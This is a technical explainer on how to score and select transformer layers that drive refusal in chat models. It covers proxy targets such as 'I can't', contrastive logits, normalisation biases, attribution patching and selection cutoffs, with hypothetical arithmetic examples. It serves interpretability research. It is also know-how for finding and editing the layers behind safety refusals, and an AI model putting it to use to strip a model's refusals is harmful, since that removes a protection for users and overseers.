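Log-odds are also better than log-probabilities for averaging over prompts. As in the two-block example, using log-probabilities shrinks every effect on a prompt by a factor of $1-p(t)$, so a prompt where the target has a probability of 0.99 counts a fiftieth as much as one where it has 0.5. A ranking built on log-probabilities can therefore reflect mostly the prompts on which the model was least sure to refuse.

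### How well "I can't" tracks refusal

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as $\log p(\text{"I can't"})$, summing the probabilities of the versions with a straight and a curly apostrophe. They checked this measure against the model's replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, which an AI grader and human reviewers had labelled. The model refused 3,516 prompts (32.0%). It answered 37.3% of the harmful ones and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones.

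The phrase covers about 88% of the refusals, so roughly 420 took some other form. On a balanced sample, its log-probability has an AUROC of 0.764. This means the phrase has a higher log-probability on a randomly chosen refused prompt than on a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That AUROC is surprisingly low. If 88% of refusals open with "I can't", the phrase should be far more likely on those prompts than on prompts the model answered, and the AUROC should be above 0.9. Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. In one table the phrase has an average probability of 0.63 on harmful prompts, but the cutoffs separating predicted refusals from predicted answers lie near a log-probability of −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. The cutoffs apply to a regression's predictions, not the model's own output, which may explain some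 of the gap. Anyone using this proxy should probably measure it again on their own prompts.

Habibi and colleagues chose layer 10 of 28 by testing edits, then predicted the phrase's log-probability from features of that layer's activations. They didn't use the phrase to rank layers, so their accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of how good such a ranking would be. AUROC compares prompts with each other, whereas a ranking compares layers on the same prompts. If some topics make "I can't" more likely for reasons unrelated to refusal, the AUROC falls, but the order of the layers may not change.

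A consistent bias towards particular layers would do more damage. Suppose one layer determines whether the model refuses, and a later one determines whether a refusal begins "I can't" or "I'm sorry". A gradient of $\log p(\text{"I can't"})$ attributes the output to both layers, and the later one may rank higher. On the 12% of refusals with other wording, the gradient measures each layer's effect on a phrase that the model was not going to produce. It would help to rank the layers again with a different refusal opening, and to keep only prompts on which the target matches what the model does. Arditi and colleagues filtered their test prompts in this second way, dropping harmful prompts with log-odds below zero and harmless ones with log-odds above zero.

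The proxy tracked the effects of an intervention fairly well. After Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, the phrase's average probability on harmful prompts rose from 0.63 to 0.98. An AI judge classed 74% of the replies to 100 harmful prompts as refusals before fine-tuning and 97% after. This agreement is less impressive because the researchers had added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in the training data. If the training examples had refused in other words, the phrase's probability might not have reflected much of the change.

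### A phrase needs several positions

The model predicts "I" at the last position of the prompt, "can" at the position of "I", and "'t" at the position of "can". Much of the meaning depends on "'t", since "I can" also begins "I can help with that".

A score measured only at the end of the prompt will therefore make late layers look less important than they are. No attention follows the final layer, so its score at that position can't reflect any effect on the choice between "I can" and "I can't", even if the layer strongly influences that choice two positions later. Adding up each layer's scores over all three positions fixes this with little extra computation.

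### What a contrasting token removes

A model has to get many things right at once to predict a token. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Gradient × input, which is gradient × activation applied to the words of the prompt, usually gives the most credit to "from". That word matters because the verb after it should end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying". When they differentiated the output for "barking" minus the output for "crying", the credit moved to "dog".

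The same subtraction can be applied to refusal. A hypothetical layer detects the end of the user's message and raises the logits of all common reply openings. Before it acts, "Sorry" and "Sure" both have a logit of 1, and the other tokens together have the same weight in the softmax as one token with a logit of 2. "Sorry" then has a probability of 21%. The layer adds 2 to the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure". This doubles the probability of "Sorry" to 42% and raises its log-probability by 0.69, so the layer looks important for refusal if the score is based on "Sorry" alone. The difference between the two logits stays at zero, so the layer's contrastive score is correctly zero.

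Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, compared the two kinds of objective directly. Their method changes an activation by following a gradient, and they tried both the logit of the target alone and the margin, the target's logit minus its rival's. For a change of length $\epsilon$ at the final layer, the largest possible gain in the margin is $\epsilon\|d\|$, where $d = u_t - u_f$ is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding columns. Following the target's column alone gains only

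$$\epsilon\,\|d\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and $u_t$. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the gain is negative. This happens, for instance, when the rival's column points the same way as the target's and is twice as long, because every step then raises the rival twice as much.

The experiment changed the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that the model would treat a singular subject as plural, or the reverse. A separate probe checked the result. With the margin, the intervention scored 0.94 for completeness (how fully the intended property changed), compared with 0.74 for the target alone. Selectivity (how well an unrelated property was preserved) was 0.81 for both, so the contrast made the change more complete but didn't reduce side effects. The test covers grammar at one layer, so it supports contrastive targets in general but doesn't show that they pick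 better layers for refusal.

It also overstates the problem with log-probabilities, because the target-only objective was a raw logit. The gradient of a log-probability already subtracts the probability-weighted average of all tokens' logit gradients, as the formula for $g_L$ shows. If "Sorry" and "Sure" share nearly all the probability, the gradient of $\log p(\text{"Sorry"})$ points in almost the same direction as the gradient of the margin. Using the margin instead makes the most difference when the probability is spread over many openings, as it tends to be when a model answers a harmless request.

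With a gradient norm, the subtraction has to come first. Yin and Neubig take the norm of the difference between the two gradients. Subtracting one norm from the other would remove the shared part only by chance, because two gradients with equal norms can point in different directions. With gradient × activation, the order makes no difference.

### Choosing the contrast

A contrastive score depends as much on $f$ as on $t$. "Sorry" against "Sure" asks about refusing versus agreeing, while "Sorry" against "I" mostly asks how a refusal is worded. Using a set of tokens on each side makes the result less dependent on one word. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight refusal openings, including "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and eight compliant ones, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". A natural way to compare two such sets, $R$ and $C$, is

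$$\log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log\sum_{f\in C} e^{z_f}$$

This gives the most weight to the openings the model is most likely to use. Khorasani and colleagues propose a simpler version, which adds up the logits in one set and subtracts those in the other. This version gives an opening the model never uses as much weight as the most likely one. It also fails to cancel influences shared by all the logits if the sets have different sizes, because raising every logit by 1 then changes the total.

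A layer might score highly on such a target only because it has a large effect on tokens in general. To test for this, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* repeats the measurement with 16 pairs of random token sets as controls, half of them matched to the original tokens by unembedding vector length. It then divides the refusal result by the median control result. A ratio near 1 means the attention parts or MLPs being tested favour refusal no more than they favour arbitrary words.

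A contrast can also compare whole replies. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, built steering vectors with the objective

$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}}\mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}}\mid x)$$

where $y_{\text{pos}}$ is a preferred answer, such as a truthful one, and $y_{\text{neg}}$ a dispreferred one. Their method, GrAInS, uses integrated gradients to find the parts of the input that push the model most strongly towards each answer. It masks them, records how the activations change at every layer, and turns the changes into one steering vector per layer.

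Replacing GrAInS's contrastive objective with the log-likelihood of a single answer lowered the results by 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points across four combinations of model and benchmark. On questions that test truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.2% without steering, 45.3% with the single-answer objective and 47.4% with the contrastive one, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the contrast. Since GrAInS scores parts of the input and steers at every layer, the comparison doesn't test which objective is better for choosing a layer.

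A contrast does not make up for a weak scoring formula either. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) used contrastive versions of several scores to find the most important words in film reviews, then measured how much of a review a second model had to rewrite before a classifier's prediction changed. With one of the rewriting models tested, this was 32% when gradient norm chose the words, 44% with integrated gradients and 44% with random choice. The paper's contrastive version of integrated gradients rescaled the scores for the two labels before subtracting them, which may have contributed to the poor result.

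### Targets that need no token

C-Δθ uses divergence, which doesn't require choosing particular words. But a layer then gets the same credit for shifting the reply towards refusal as for shifting it into another language. Habibi and colleagues used divergence to measure side effects, and preferred layers where it was small. Divergence is a reasonable target only if the two prompts being compared differ in little besides the behaviour.

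The other way to avoid choosing a token is to differentiate an internal signal. Researchers tried this on Gemma-2-2b-it, a 26-layer model. They used the projection of the residual stream on the refusal direction at layer 15, taken at the last position of the prompt. They computed the gradient of this signal with respect to the activations at layer 5 and compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation into a few recognisable concepts. The features most aligned with the gradient should be those that most increase the refusal signal ten layers later.

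They wrote three borderline prompts, all of which the model normally answers. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The top features included death and infectious disease for a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and scams and fakes for one about getting a client to pay for a service. Adding one of these features at layer 5 made the model refuse and give a matching reason. With the infectious disease feature, for example, it warned of a potentially dangerous pathogen. On the hugging prompt, the features that pointed most strongly away from refusal included social gestures and farewells.

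These results suggest that early layers contribute to refusal through concepts that make a request look harmful. A target such as "Sorry" would have mixed these influences with everything that affects wording. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers picked the prompts by hand and found the method sensitive to phrasing. They also didn't expect it to give readable features for requests that the model would clearly refuse or clearly answer.

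This target cannot show which layers above 15 are worth editing. Information flows only upwards, so changes at layer 16 or above cannot affect the stream at layer 15, and the gradient at those layers is exactly zero. The zeros result from where the researcher placed the target and are not evidence about whether late layers matter for refusal. At layer 15 itself, the gradient at the last position is $\hat r$, so its norm is 1 on every prompt. Using this target also assumes that layer 15 is a good place to measure refusal, which is close to the question a layer ranking is supposed to answer.

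### When the first token doesn't show the decision

Some replies refuse without opening with a refusal. Habibi and colleagues' data has labels for direct refusals, replies that redirect the user, and replies that refuse only part of a request. Redirections and partial refusals may begin like ordinary answers, in which case a target at the first token comes too early to measure the refusal. In the language model Sarvam-30B, refusal forms over many generated tokens.

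The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, because their first token begins the thinking, not the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) traces the decision to refuse by cutting off the written reasoning after each sentence, letting the model finish ten times from that point, and scoring the results. The reasoning influences whether the model refuses. On the prompts chosen for this test, different lines of reasoning from the same prompt led to different outcomes, but the outcome hardly varied once the reasoning was complete.

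The signal can also change during the model's thinking. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applied a refusal probe at every token position in the thinking of two reasoning models and found a sharp drop in the probe's score, which the paper calls the refusal cliff. Cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. A layer score would therefore depend on where in the thinking the researcher measured it.

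One remedy is to keep the written reasoning fixed and place the target at the first token of the final answer. This measures which layers turn finished reasoning into a refusal. It leaves out the layers that shaped the reasoning, because the gradient can't pass through the step that picks each token. An activation early in the reasoning may have led the model to write "this could hurt someone", but with the text fixed, that influence doesn't appear in the score.

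Khorasani and colleagues found a partial way around this for text editing. When computing gradients, they replace each chosen token with a probability-weighted average of all token embeddings, which lets the gradient flow back through words not yet written. But the gradient weakens with distance. In one example, they steered "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy, and the next sentence began with "She", but the gradient didn't reach back far enough to change the earlier reference to the boy. Reasoning that runs to hundreds of tokens would be much harder. For behaviour that develops over a long reply, editing a layer and grading complete replies is still the more direct test.

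## Can the score favour some depths whatever the behaviour?

A layer profile plots a score against layer number. Some of its shape would appear with any target token, so its peak may not be where the model computes the behaviour. The norm of the residual stream changes with depth, every layer normalises the stream before using it, and both affect the scores.

### The stream gets longer with depth

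If 64 additions each had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have length $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Streams in real models usually grow faster than that. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream lengthens by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, becoming nearly five times as long. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers of many models.

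The layers' additions don't always grow as fast as the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of both in Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) on ten arithmetic problems. Relative to the stream, the additions stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers.

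Length matters because each attention part and MLP reads a normalised copy of the stream. Many current models use RMSNorm, which (leaving out a small constant) is

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,h}{\|h\|}$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream and $\gamma$ is a vector of learned gains, one per entry. After this division, only the stream's direction counts. A nudge of length 5 can turn a stream of length 100 by 2.9 degrees, but it can turn a stream of length 488 by only 0.6 degrees, so the next layer sees about a fifth of the change. The gradient norm assumes a nudge of the same length at every layer, so it tends to favour early layers.

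Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two prompts' activations, and that difference tends to grow with the stream's length. The two trends would cancel if the gradient shrank in inverse proportion to that length, but it usually shrinks less because the gradient at every layer includes the same direct part $g_L$.

Suppose the direct part has length 0.002 and the indirect part has length 0.8 divided by the length of the stream. Suppose also that the difference between the prompts is always 30% as long as the stream, and that both parts point in the same direction as this difference.

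| Layer (of 48) | Stream length | Gradient norm | Difference between prompts | Gradient × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.0100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 23 | 221 | 0.0056 | 66 | 0.37 |
| 41 | 488 | 0.0036 | 146 | 0.53 |

No layer in this example has a special role in the behaviour, yet layer 5 ranks first by gradient norm and layer 41 ranks first by gradient × difference.

The size of the bias in a real model is hard to predict from the stream's length alone. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 pretrained models and found that the gains $\gamma$ also grow with depth, especially those in front of the MLPs. In LLaMA-2 7B (32 layers), about 99% of the entries of $\gamma$ follow the same upward path. A larger gain makes a layer respond more to a given turn of the stream, which offsets some of the effect of length. However, *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026)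 reports that later layers in standard models turn the stream progressively less. Length can also be misleading. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found single activations more than 3,000 times the average, so a few entries may largely determine the length by which the model divides all the others.

### Why scores near the output cancel

Because the model also normalises the final vector before computing the logits, doubling $h_L$ changes nothing. For any quantity $f$ computed from the logits, and any positive number $c$,

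$$f(c\,h_L) = f(h_L)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$g_L \cdot h_L = 0$$

Gradient × activation for the whole final vector is zero on every prompt and for every target, even though removing that vector would destroy the prediction. This is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions.

The final vector is the sum of the embedding $e$ and every layer's addition, so it follows that

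$$e \cdot g_L + \sum_{l} b_l \cdot g_L = 0$$

The direct effects of all the components must sum to zero, so a large positive score for one layer requires negative scores elsewhere.

The two-block example shows how this affects a ranking. Its final vector was $(2, 2)$, and the margin between "Sorry" and "Sure" was the first coordinate. If we apply RMSNorm with all gains set to 1 before reading the margin, the vector becomes $(1, 1)$ and the margin is 1. The gradient of the margin with respect to the final vector before normalisation is $(0.25, -0.25)$. The exact effects in the table come from removing one component's addition from that vector and normalising again.

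| Component | Adds | Direct effect from the gradient | Direct effect with the normaliser fixed | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Block 1 | (0.5, 2) | −0.375 | 0.25 | −0.41 |
| Block 2 | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Sum | (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

Block 1 now has a negative direct effect. Most of what it writes lengthens the vector without favouring "Sorry", and dividing by the length then shrinks everything that does favour it. The negative score is accurate in that deleting block 1's addition would raise the margin. But a researcher could easily misread the score as evidence that block 1 works against refusal. Block 1 would lower the margin of any pair of tokens whose margin depends on the first coordinate in the same way.

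Direct logit attribution usually keeps the normaliser at its original value, 2 in this case. The effects then add up to the margin, but block 1 gets the wrong sign. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes the same discrepancy in real models, which arises because removing a component changes the normaliser.

Scores for the whole stream also behave oddly just below the top. Let $h_{\text{mid}}$ be the stream that the last MLP reads, $g_{\text{mid}}$ the gradient there, and $m$ what the MLP adds. The MLP normalises its input, so making $h_{\text{mid}}$ longer leaves $m$ unchanged, and

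$$g_{\text{mid}} \cdot h_{\text{mid}} = g_L \cdot h_{\text{mid}} = -\,g_L \cdot m$$

The score for everything the model has added to the residual stream up to that point equals the last MLP's direct effect with the sign reversed. A whole-stream profile that falls to zero over the last few layers is therefore not evidence of whether those layers matter. Scoring each layer's own addition, $g_l \cdot b_l$, avoids this problem, although the direct parts of those scores must still sum to zero.

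### Should the normaliser be held fixed?

Nanda recommends treating the normaliser as a constant during the backward pass when patching large activations. In the two-block example, suppose the other prompt's final vector is $(-2, 2)$, which has the same length as the original and a margin of −1. Patching it in changes the margin by −2. The ordinary gradient predicts −1, while fixing the normaliser gives the correct −2. But if the other vector is $(2, 2.4)$, the margin changes by −0.09. The ordinary gradient predicts −0.10, while the fixed version predicts zero because it ignores the change in length.

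Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only normalises. They found that holding the normaliser fixed improves the estimate when the two vectors have equal lengths, and almost always when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. It often makes the estimate worse when the vectors are close together. They left testing this in a real model to others.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared attribution patching with exact patching in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and in a version of the model without normalisation, on prompts where the model has to supply the right name. The researchers expected attribution patching to be more accurate without normalisation, but it wasn't. Other nonlinear steps, such as attention and the MLPs, presumably cause most of the error on those prompts. The test covers one small model and one task, so normalisation could still matter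 more when someone patches a whole residual stream.

### Patching curves that must end high

Exact patching avoids these approximation errors, but a curve of whole-stream patch scores across layers still ends at the same value whatever the behaviour. The final vector at the last position determines the next-token probabilities, so copying it from another prompt reproduces that prompt's next-token output. The curve therefore ends at 100% of the difference between the two prompts' outputs, and a lower layer can score higher only if its patch overshoots the other prompt's output.

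The start of the curve is often fixed too. Chat models wrap each message in a template, so a harmful and a harmless request usually end in the same token. Their embeddings at the last position are then identical, so swapping them has no effect. The curve then has to rise from 0% to 100% for any behaviour that differs between the prompts.

Only the scores between those two points are informative. Suppose that patching at the last position transfers 2% of the difference at layer 10 of 32, 85% at layer 16, 91% at layer 24 and 100% at layer 32. The maximum is at layer 32, but most of the rise happens between layers 10 and 16, where the information that separates the prompts reaches the last position in a form that later layers can use. At layer 32, the patch replaces a finished answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on refusal, whole-stream patching had its largest effects at late layers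 in all three models, which may be partly due to this built-in rise. To see what each layer contributes, a researcher can plot the increase from one layer to the next, or patch only what each layer adds.

### Averages over near-certain prompts

Using log-probabilities multiplies every score on a prompt by $1-p$. This doesn't change the ranking of layers on that prompt, but it can reverse their ranking in an average over prompts.

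Suppose prompt A has a target probability of 0.99 and prompt B has 0.5. In log-odds, layer 10 scores 3 on A and 1 on B, while layer 25 scores 1 on A and 2 on B. Layer 10 has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. In log-probabilities, the scores on A shrink to 0.03 and 0.01, and those on B to 0.5 and 1. Layer 25 now has the higher average, 0.51 against 0.27, because the scores on A are too small to affect the averages much.

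This favours the layers that matter most on prompts where the model is unsure, whether those layers are early or late. For refusal, those prompts may be borderline requests rather than plainly harmful ones. Averaging log-odds, or ranking the layers separately on each prompt and averaging the ranks, gives more weight to prompts where the model is confident.

Averaging can also hide a layer whose effect changes sign from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio,

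$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_n I_n\right|}{\sum_n |I_n|}$$

where $I_n$ is the exact effect of a patch on prompt pair $n$. Effects of 1, 1 and −1 give a ratio of about 0.67. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They found cancellation to be frequent. Reporting the ratio next to an average of absolute values would tell an editor whether a high-scoring layer consistently supports the behaviour.

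### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which set how much the head reads from each position. When one weight is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, so the gradient through the softmax is tiny even if a large change would make the head read from a different position entirely.

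Suppose a head gives one position a score that is 6 higher than the combined score of the rest. The position's attention weight is 0.998, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score by 8, the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02, about 2% of the real change. The gradient can also overestimate the change. If the two scores start equal, the derivative is 0.25 and the gradient predicts that the same patch will lower the weight by 2, although a weight of 0.5 can't fall by more than 0.5.

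Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the softmax exactly. They take the queries or keys from the other prompt, calculate the new attention weights, and use a gradient only to estimate how those weights affect the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Their full method, AtP*, combines this correction with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to expose effects that cancel.

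They tested it on the Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On one pair of prompts, where the model had to name the country of Barcelona or of Beijing, plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B low, and the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement. GradDrop helped less with averages over many prompts than with single pairs, because the cancellation tends to depend on the pair. Since a layer score is usually an average, GradDrop's extra backward passes may not be worth running to choose a layer.

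The results held with three different output measures, including log-odds. But on the name-completion prompts, AtP* performed notably worse when the researchers restored clean activations in the other prompt's run instead of disrupting the clean run, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

These errors can distort a comparison between depths because they affect only layers with further layers above them. The final layer's addition goes straight to the final normalisation, so there is no later attention to saturate and no indirect effect to cancel the direct one. If saturation and cancellation mostly hide real effects, as in the cases that Kramár and colleagues set out to fix, gradient scores will underrate early and middle layers compared with late ones. Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could be considerable. When they skipped a layer in the second half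 of Llama 3.1 70B, the computations in the layers after it changed much less than when they skipped one in the first half, although both skips affected the output at the current position about equally. The late layers' effects were therefore mostly direct. Nobody has measured this bias for whole layers. Kramár and colleagues tested only neurons and parts of attention heads, and they suggest ordinary patching for layers.

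### Controls for depth bias

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* divides a score by the median for arbitrary tokens, and the same control works for a layer profile. If "Sorry" and "table" both produce a peak at layer 28 of 32, the peak can't be specific to refusal. The control tokens should have similar probabilities to the real target, or the comparison should use log-odds. The division can overcorrect, because a late layer that influences every next token also influences "Sorry", and editing it may still change refusal, probably with more side effects.

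A second control replaces each layer's addition with random vectors of the same length. The typical size of the resulting score can be calculated without running the model again:

$$\text{control}_l = \frac{\|g_l\|\,\|b_l\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing the real score by the typical random value cancels the lengths of the gradient and the layer's addition, leaving $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta_l$, where $\theta_l$ is the angle between them. In a stream 4,096 entries wide, a cosine of 0.05 is 3.2 times the typical random value. The ratio shows how well a layer's addition lines up with the target but discards its size, so a layer that adds almost nothing can still score highly. It is therefore most useful alongside the original score. Zhao and colleagues used a related control when they ranked the tokens in a model's written reasoning. Copying in the activations of high-scoring tokens recovered much of the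 model's answer, but controls matched for length did not.

Researchers can also express scores relative to the length of the stream. Multiplying the gradient norm by $\|h_l\|/100$ gives the largest first-order change that a nudge of 1% of the stream's length could cause. In the GPT-2 XL illustration, this moves the top rank from layer 5 to layer 41, the same reversal that gradient × difference produced. Neither unit is neutral, so the choice should depend on the planned edit. The plain gradient norm suits a steering vector with the same length at every layer, and the relative version suits one scaled to the stream. Nguyen and colleagues similarly divide the refusal direction by the average length of the activations at each layer, so that it doesn't appear to strengthen with depth merely because the stream grows.

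All of these controls still rely on the gradient. To check the gradient itself, a researcher can patch a sample of layers exactly and compare the results with the estimates. The sample has to include low-scoring layers, because exact tests of the top few catch overestimates but can't reveal a low-scoring layer whose effect the gradient underestimates. Exact patching of every layer at one position is usually feasible, so sampling is most useful when the candidates are combinations of layers and token positions. A 32-layer model has 6,400 such combinations on a 200-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues test the highest-scoring components one by one, then patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test on that difference gives an upper limit, at a chosen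 confidence level, on the largest effect that the gradient could have missed. The method assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which is less likely to hold for whole layers than for the small components they studied.

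## How large must a score be to count as a significant contribution?

A ranking of layers doesn't show how many to edit. If layer 8 scores 4.0 and layer 7 scores 1.2, an editor might choose layer 8, both layers, or only layer 7 if layer 8's high score looks like an artefact of depth. Researchers don't agree on a cutoff. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes the step from scores to a selected set of components as a series of heuristics and design choices.

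### Six rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a model's eight layers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 4.0, in order from layer 1 to layer 8.

| Rule | Layers selected | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 8 | One layer is enough, and its score is not an artefact |
| Top three | 6, 7, 8 | The same number of layers matters for every behaviour |
| At least half of the maximum | 8 | The highest score is a sound yardstick for the rest |
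| Enough layers to reach 80% of the total | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Scores are positive and can be added up |
| Top quarter | 7, 8 | The same fraction matters in every model |
| Highest score after removing outliers | 7 | An extreme score is an error |

Datta and colleagues' formula selects the single layer with the highest total score over a set of editing questions. Nguyen and colleagues keep the top five layers. C-Δθ ranks components from all layers together and keeps a fixed top fraction.

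A cutoff based on the maximum depends heavily on a single layer's score. If layer 8 scored 1.9 instead of 4.0, half the maximum would be 0.95, and layers 6 and 7 would qualify even though their own scores hadn't changed.

Under the 80% rule, the selected layers' scores must add up to at least 6.8 of the total 8.5. Layers 6 to 8 add up to only 6.2, so layer 5 has to be included. The rule treats the scores as shares of a whole, but total effects don't add up that way. Negative scores are also a problem because they can bring the total close to zero.

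The outlier rule uses a fence proposed by the statistician John Tukey. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the lower and upper quartiles, the upper fence is

$$Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

The quartiles here are 0.35 and 1.1, the medians of the lower and upper four scores. With $k = 1$ the fence is 1.85, so the rule discards layer 8 and selects layer 7. The more usual $k = 1.5$ raises the fence to about 2.2, which still excludes layer 8. Discarding layer 8 makes sense if its score comes from one of the depth effects described above. But a behaviour that depended on one layer would produce the same pattern, and the rule would then discard the correct layer. A small difference in score can also change which layer is selected. With $k = 1$, the rule would discard layer 8 at a score of 1.9 but select it at 1.8.

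### Cutoffs without gradients

A gradient score has no natural scale, which is why most of these rules compare layers with each other. Some other scores do have one. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, compute a difference-of-means vector at each layer and use it to classify the examples it came from. They steer only the layers where this classifier's F1 score is above 0.7. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true positives that the classifier finds):

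$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The number of steered layers can therefore vary with the behaviour, and no layer has to qualify. A threshold of 0.7 is less demanding than it sounds. On a balanced dataset, a classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.67. If four fifths of the examples are positive, the same classifier gets 0.89. Testing a vector on the data that produced it also gives a higher score than testing it on new prompts would.

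Vogels and colleagues used the same threshold for six models. They varied it in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) on five datasets and found that steering became less effective above about 0.8, because too few layers qualified. This supports avoiding a very strict cutoff, but it doesn't show that F1, a measure of readability, identifies the layers where steering works best.

*LLM-VA* combines readability with a measure of influence. The method edits weights to reduce both harmful answers and over-refusal, by making a model's tendency to answer depend more on whether it judges the request to be safe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, train two linear classifiers on the output of every attention part and MLP. One separates answered from refused requests and the other separates benign from toxic ones. Each part then gets the score

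$$C_a \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_a + C_b \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_b$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is a classifier's accuracy on validation data. $C$, the influence, is the cosine of the angle between that classifier's direction and the corresponding direction in the final residual stream.

Multiplying by accuracy is meant to exclude parts that are influential but hard to read, but it does so only weakly because a classifier that guesses at random is right half the time. A part with an influence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.5 scores 0.45, the same as one with an influence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.9. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy before multiplying would fix this. Like direct logit attribution, the influence term does not measure indirect effects.

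The method keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring parts, between 30 and 60 depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it keeps 42 of the 64 parts, far from isolating a few critical layers. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number, most models did best in the middle of the range. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed fairly steady until the selection began to include early layers, then fell sharply. They chose the cutoff based on the results of the edits, which is more defensible than picking a round number but requires running some of the edits that scoring layers was meant to avoid.

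### Is the ranking reliable?

A large average can come from very few prompts. Suppose the scores in the example are averages over 20 prompts, and layer 8 scores 80 on one prompt and zero on the other 19. Its average is still 4.0, the highest in the model.

The bootstrap is a simple way to detect this. The researcher draws 20 prompts with replacement from the original 20, ranks the layers again, and repeats this a thousand times. The share of resamples in which a layer ranks first shows how much its position depends on which prompts were chosen. The unusual prompt will be missing from about 36% of the resamples ($0.95^{20}$), and layer 8 scores zero in those. If the other layers score about the same on every prompt, layer 8 ranks first in 64% of resamples and last in 36%.

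Each resample should use the same prompts for every layer, because the ranking depends on differences between layers. Layer 7 scores 0.2 higher than layer 6 on average. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1.6 across prompts, then with 64 prompts its standard error is 0.2, and layer 7 scores higher in about 84% of resamples. With 256 prompts the standard error halves, and layer 7 scores higher in about 98%. Someone with only 64 prompts would do better to test both layers than to treat the order as settled.

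Méloux and colleagues applied this kind of test to circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They created 100 resampled datasets and ran the whole selection procedure on each. They also reworded prompts, changed the patching method, and replaced the mean score with the median. The selected circuits varied considerably under nearly all of these changes.

Gradient approximation was only part of the reason the selected edges varied. In GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task, even exact patching effects varied widely between prompts. The approximations added more error, and the cutoff could then turn small score differences into large differences in which edges were selected. A ranking of 32 layers may be steadier than a ranking of thousands of edges, but researchers seldom report the uncertainty needed to check this.

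A ranking can be the same in every resample and still reflect layer depth rather than the behaviour. The control with unrelated target tokens can test for this too. With enough tokens, it gives a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores a layer gets when the target is unrelated to the behaviour. If a layer scores at least as high for nine of 199 unrelated tokens as for the real target, the p-value is $(1+9)/(1+199)$, or 5%.

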